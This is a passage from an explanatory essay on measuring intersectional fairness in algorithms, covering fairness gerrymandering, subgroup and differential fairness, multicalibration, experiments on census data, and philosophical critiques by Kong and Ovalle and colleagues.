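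None of these methods can show that software is fair when the evidence is missing. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences in how often the software missed patients who later returned to hospital. They attributed this to the small samples and did not conclude that the software treated the groups equally. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking fairness for small groups is a moral problem as well as a statistical one. An audit that includes six elderly Hispanic women will probably find no significant gap, even if one exists. Somebody then has to make a moral judgment about whether the software should count as fair until proven otherwise.

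### Fairness gerrymandering

Software that meets a fairness standard for each attribute separately can still fail every combined group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In their example, software selects a person only if he is a Black man or she is a white woman. With 100 people in each group, the results are:

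| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by gender and by race would find no gap. This problem can arise unintentionally, and Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of it when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common techniques for making software fairer often satisfied tests on single attributes but left substantial gaps between combined groups. It recommends auditing both single attributes and combined groups.

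A researcher can check every group directly when there are two attributes, but twenty yes-or-no attributes make more than a million combined groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is about as hard as predicting the software's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If a rule based on race, gender and age predicts who will be rejected, the software treats the group that the rule picks out differently. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can find such a rule in every case, but ordinary machine-learning tools often find one in practice.

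The researchers used this to train fairer software. One program adjusts the software, another searches for the group with the largest violation, and the two take turns until the violations are small. In a test on crime data with 18 protected attributes, the method made false positive rates approximately equal across a very large number of groups while keeping the predictions useful.

### Subgroup fairness

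Requiring equality for every conceivable group would be impossible, because any software that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to groups that a rule can define from protected attributes. Their standard, subgroup fairness, also takes account of each group's size:

group's share of people × difference between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ tolerance

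The next table applies it to the invented company from the first section, which hired 27.8% of its applicants.

| | Share of applicants | Hiring rate | Difference from 27.8% | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | 30% | 2.2 points | 1.10 |
| White women | 30% | 28% | 0.2 points | 0.06 |
| Black men | 15% | 26% | 1.8 points | 0.27 |
| Black women | 5% | 10% | 17.8 points | 0.89 |

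By this measure, the company's slight preference for white men is a bigger violation than its treatment of Black women. With a tolerance of 2 points, the company would pass even if it hired no Black women. A group that makes up less than 2% of applicants could never fail the test. Similarly, New York's Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out groups that small.

Kearns and colleagues weight groups by size because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate reliably. This justifies caution about such a group's result, but it does not reduce the harm to each member. Like New York's 2% limit, the weighting also depends on a group's percentage of the data, not the number of people in the group.

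### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, objected to this weighting because it gives least protection to minorities. Their alternative, differential fairness, compares every pair of combined groups and leaves size out. For each possible outcome, it requires

e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ (rate for one group ÷ rate for another) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>

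The smaller ε is, the more similar the groups' rates must be. The four-fifths rule, applied to the same ratios, corresponds to an ε of 0.22. At the invented company, white men's hiring rate is three times that of Black women, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If the company hired no Black women, ε would be infinite.

Any software that meets this standard for combined groups also meets it for each attribute alone. In Foulds and colleagues' example of a university's admissions, the largest ratio was 4.5 between combined groups, 2.4 between races and 1.3 between genders. Software that meets subgroup fairness for combined groups can still fail it for a single attribute. At the invented company, the weighted difference is 1.16 points for all Black applicants, more than for any of the four combined groups, so an auditor would have to check Black applicants as a whole separately.

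However, differential fairness is very sensitive to chance in small groups. Suppose only five Black women applied to a company that gave each of them a 28% chance of being hired. About one time in five, it would hire none of them, and ε would be infinite even though the company had treated them fairly. Foulds and colleagues suggest adding a few imaginary people to every group before calculating the rates. With one imaginary hire and one imaginary rejection, zero out of five becomes one out of seven, or 14%. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), Foulds and colleagues instead use statistical models to estimate the rates of groups with little data.

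Foulds and colleagues also trained software to meet their standard. On the Adult Income data, which is used to predict who earns a high income, they aimed for an ε of 0.22. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.3%. The largest ratio between groups fell from 5.2 to 1.5 when they calculated it from the software's predicted probabilities, but only from 8.3 to 5.3 using its yes-or-no answers. A bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff acts on the yes-or-no answers, so the improvement for its applicants could be much smaller than the improvement in the probabilities.

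### Multicalibration

Both of these definitions can require equal selection rates. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, instead wanted predictions to be calibrated for every group. For example, of the people in each group given a 60% chance of repaying a loan, about 60% should repay it.

Predictions can be calibrated for a whole group but unfair to some of its members. Suppose half the applicants in a group have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance. A bank that predicts the average, 60%, for every applicant is calibrated for the group. If it lends only to people above 70%, it rejects everyone, including the half with a 90% chance of repaying. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring calibration in a large collection of overlapping groups, which may be defined by any information in the data.

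A program can search for a group whose predictions are too high or too low, correct them, and repeat the search. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this can be done to any existing predictor without making it less accurate. But their guarantee doesn't cover groups below a chosen minimum share of the population. In the simplest version of their proof, halving that minimum multiplies the amount of data required by 64, although they found ways to reduce this.

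Multicalibration also allows unequal outcomes when the underlying probabilities differ. Foulds and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because poverty and discrimination can themselves lower a student's grades or a borrower's chance of repaying, and software that accurately predicts those results passes the disadvantage on. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aimed to address only unfairness that arises while software learns from data, not unfairness in the data itself. Patients clearly need medical diagnoses to be accurate in every group. For college admissions, the choice of measure depends on whether the university should reward past results or make up for unequal chances, which can't be determined from any of the formulas.

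### Experiments on choosing groups

Wang and colleagues tested how the choice of groups affects software. They used 2018 census data from California to train an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods on tasks such as predicting income or a long commute.

The researchers first varied the labels for Asians and Pacific Islanders, using one broad category, two categories, or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They always judged the results on the most detailed groups. Training on detailed labels often helped, but on the commuting task, software trained with only two categories had the smallest gap between the detailed groups, perhaps because some of those groups had too few members for software to learn from. The results were similarly inconsistent when the researchers compared ways of handling people who gave their race as "Other". They recommend choosing training categories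 by experiment, but testing on the most detailed categories available.

They next tested whether software can learn to make predictions about Black women from data on other groups. They trained it on one group at a time, using the same number of people each time, and tested it only on Black women. The figures show how often the software ranks a randomly chosen Black woman with the outcome above one without it, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

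| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public health coverage | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Long commute | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

For income, it made no clear difference which groups the software was trained on. For health coverage, training on Black women seemed to help a little, but a mixture of white women and Black men worked almost as well. For commuting, no such mixture worked as well as training on Black women. The margins of error are one or two points, so only the commuting result offers much evidence that data from Black women was needed.

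This matters for any method that borrows from larger groups, since borrowing would have worked for income but less well for commuting. Another option is to invent data. *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure* (2024) proposes creating examples for small groups from the larger groups to which they belong. Wang and colleagues are wary of inventing data, especially pictures. They compare some artificially altered faces to blackface, and ask whether using them would be acceptable if only a computer ever saw them. Invented examples also cannot add information about a group beyond what was in the data used to make them.

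Finally, the researchers looked beyond the largest gap between any two groups. Success rates of 10%, 20% and 80% have the same largest gap as rates of 10%, 60% and 80%, although the middle group fares much worse in the first case. On the income task, four of the five fairness methods reduced the largest gap in how well the software recognized high earners, from 13.9 points to between 2.8 and 6.7. But all five ranked the group that most often had high incomes above the group that least often did. A small gap may matter little in one company's software, but if every employer used software with the same ranking, the same people would lose out each time.

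### Do equal rates make software fair?

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) argues that most of this research misunderstands both intersectionality and fairness. She says it studies combinations of attributes, such as being Black and being a woman, when it should study combinations of racism and sexism. Her example is the shortage of Black women in collections of face photographs. Adding more pictures of them may reduce the errors, but it does not address why they were missing. Kong suggests that the workers who collected the pictures may have thought of white men as typical people, and that technology companies employ few Black women who might have noticed the shortage.

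She also argues that if fairness requires equality among all combined groups, a researcher must keep dividing them until each group is a single person. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), a summary of her argument on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of Black women who are also working-class, queer and disabled. With 33 yes-or-no attributes, there are more possible groups than people on Earth. But if the researcher stops dividing sooner, she argues, the choice of groups is arbitrary and may hide unfairness to those left out.

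This resembles the judge's fear in *DeGraffenreid* that recognizing Black women would open the way to endless new groups. Kong draws the opposite conclusion, since she wants more attention to Black women's oppression. The dilemma shows that no formula can supply the list of groups, but the list need not be arbitrary. An auditor can choose groups by evidence of past exclusion, as the women who sued General Motors did, and researchers can add a group when new evidence appears. Shrinkage also helps, because it lets researchers include many small groups in a model without treating each noisy result as a finding.

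Kong also objects that fairness means more than an equal distribution of outcomes. The mathematics supports her, since Kearns and colleagues note that software which gives everyone the same answer satisfies all their constraints. A bank that refused every loan would therefore be fair by their definition, as would a police system that wrongly matched everyone equally often. In practice, developers rule out such extremes by also demanding accuracy.

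### The review of 30 papers

The evidence that researchers neglect power and social context comes mainly from *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, by Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers, and kept the 30 that appeared in AI journals, conferences or books. They checked each paper for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality, using three or four questions per theme. A paper counted as covering a theme if it addressed at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

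| Theme | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|
| Complexity, such as considering many groups | 97% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Relationships between social structures | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

The standard was generous, so these figures probably overstate how seriously the papers dealt with each theme. Only 7% of the papers answered three or more questions about relationships between social structures. Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of the other eight. After reading the papers more closely, the reviewers concluded that most reduced intersectionality to comparing combined groups. The reviewers also criticized other researchers for citing *Gender Shades* as a study of intersectionality, because they see it as a study of intersecting groups.

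The counts are less exact than the percentages make them look. Three people assessed 11 of the papers, but some of the other 19 had only one assessor, and deciding whether a paper implicitly discusses power takes judgment. The review also measured only what researchers wrote about, and did not test whether papers that discuss power lead to software that treats Black women better.

One of its examples is a study by Foulds and colleagues, who tested their methods on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The reviewers object that such predictions come out of selective policing and punishment, so making them more equal still helps to run that system. A judge who accepts this would want to know whether to use the software at all, which equal rates would not settle. The reviewers do not reject comparisons of combined groups, but they want researchers to explain the history behind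 the groups, state their own assumptions, and work with the communities that the software affects.

Evans and colleagues, who compare groups in their own research, give a further reason to do this. If researchers report a health gap between races without saying what they think caused it, readers may assume a genetic cause.

### What measurement has changed

The best reply to the critics is that measurement has exposed specific failures and helped correct some of them, as *Gender Shades* did. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits public scrutiny of such gaps with leading companies to withdraw systems. A general account of racism and sexism could have predicted that some software would fail Black women, but it could not have shown which products did so, how often, or whether the new versions were better. Kong's own argument about face data begins with the error rates that Buolamwini and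 Gebru measured.

The British police case shows the limits of this reply. Police chiefs already knew about the software's bias when they reversed their decision to raise the match threshold. More precise figures would not have changed who was allowed to make that decision. New York's Local Law 144 likewise requires employers to publish their figures but not to act on them.

Measurement can therefore show that software fails a group, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the result. The critics are right that equal rates do not prove that a system is just. But they have not shown that researchers could find or fix the failures without comparing groups, and *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* does not claim that they could.
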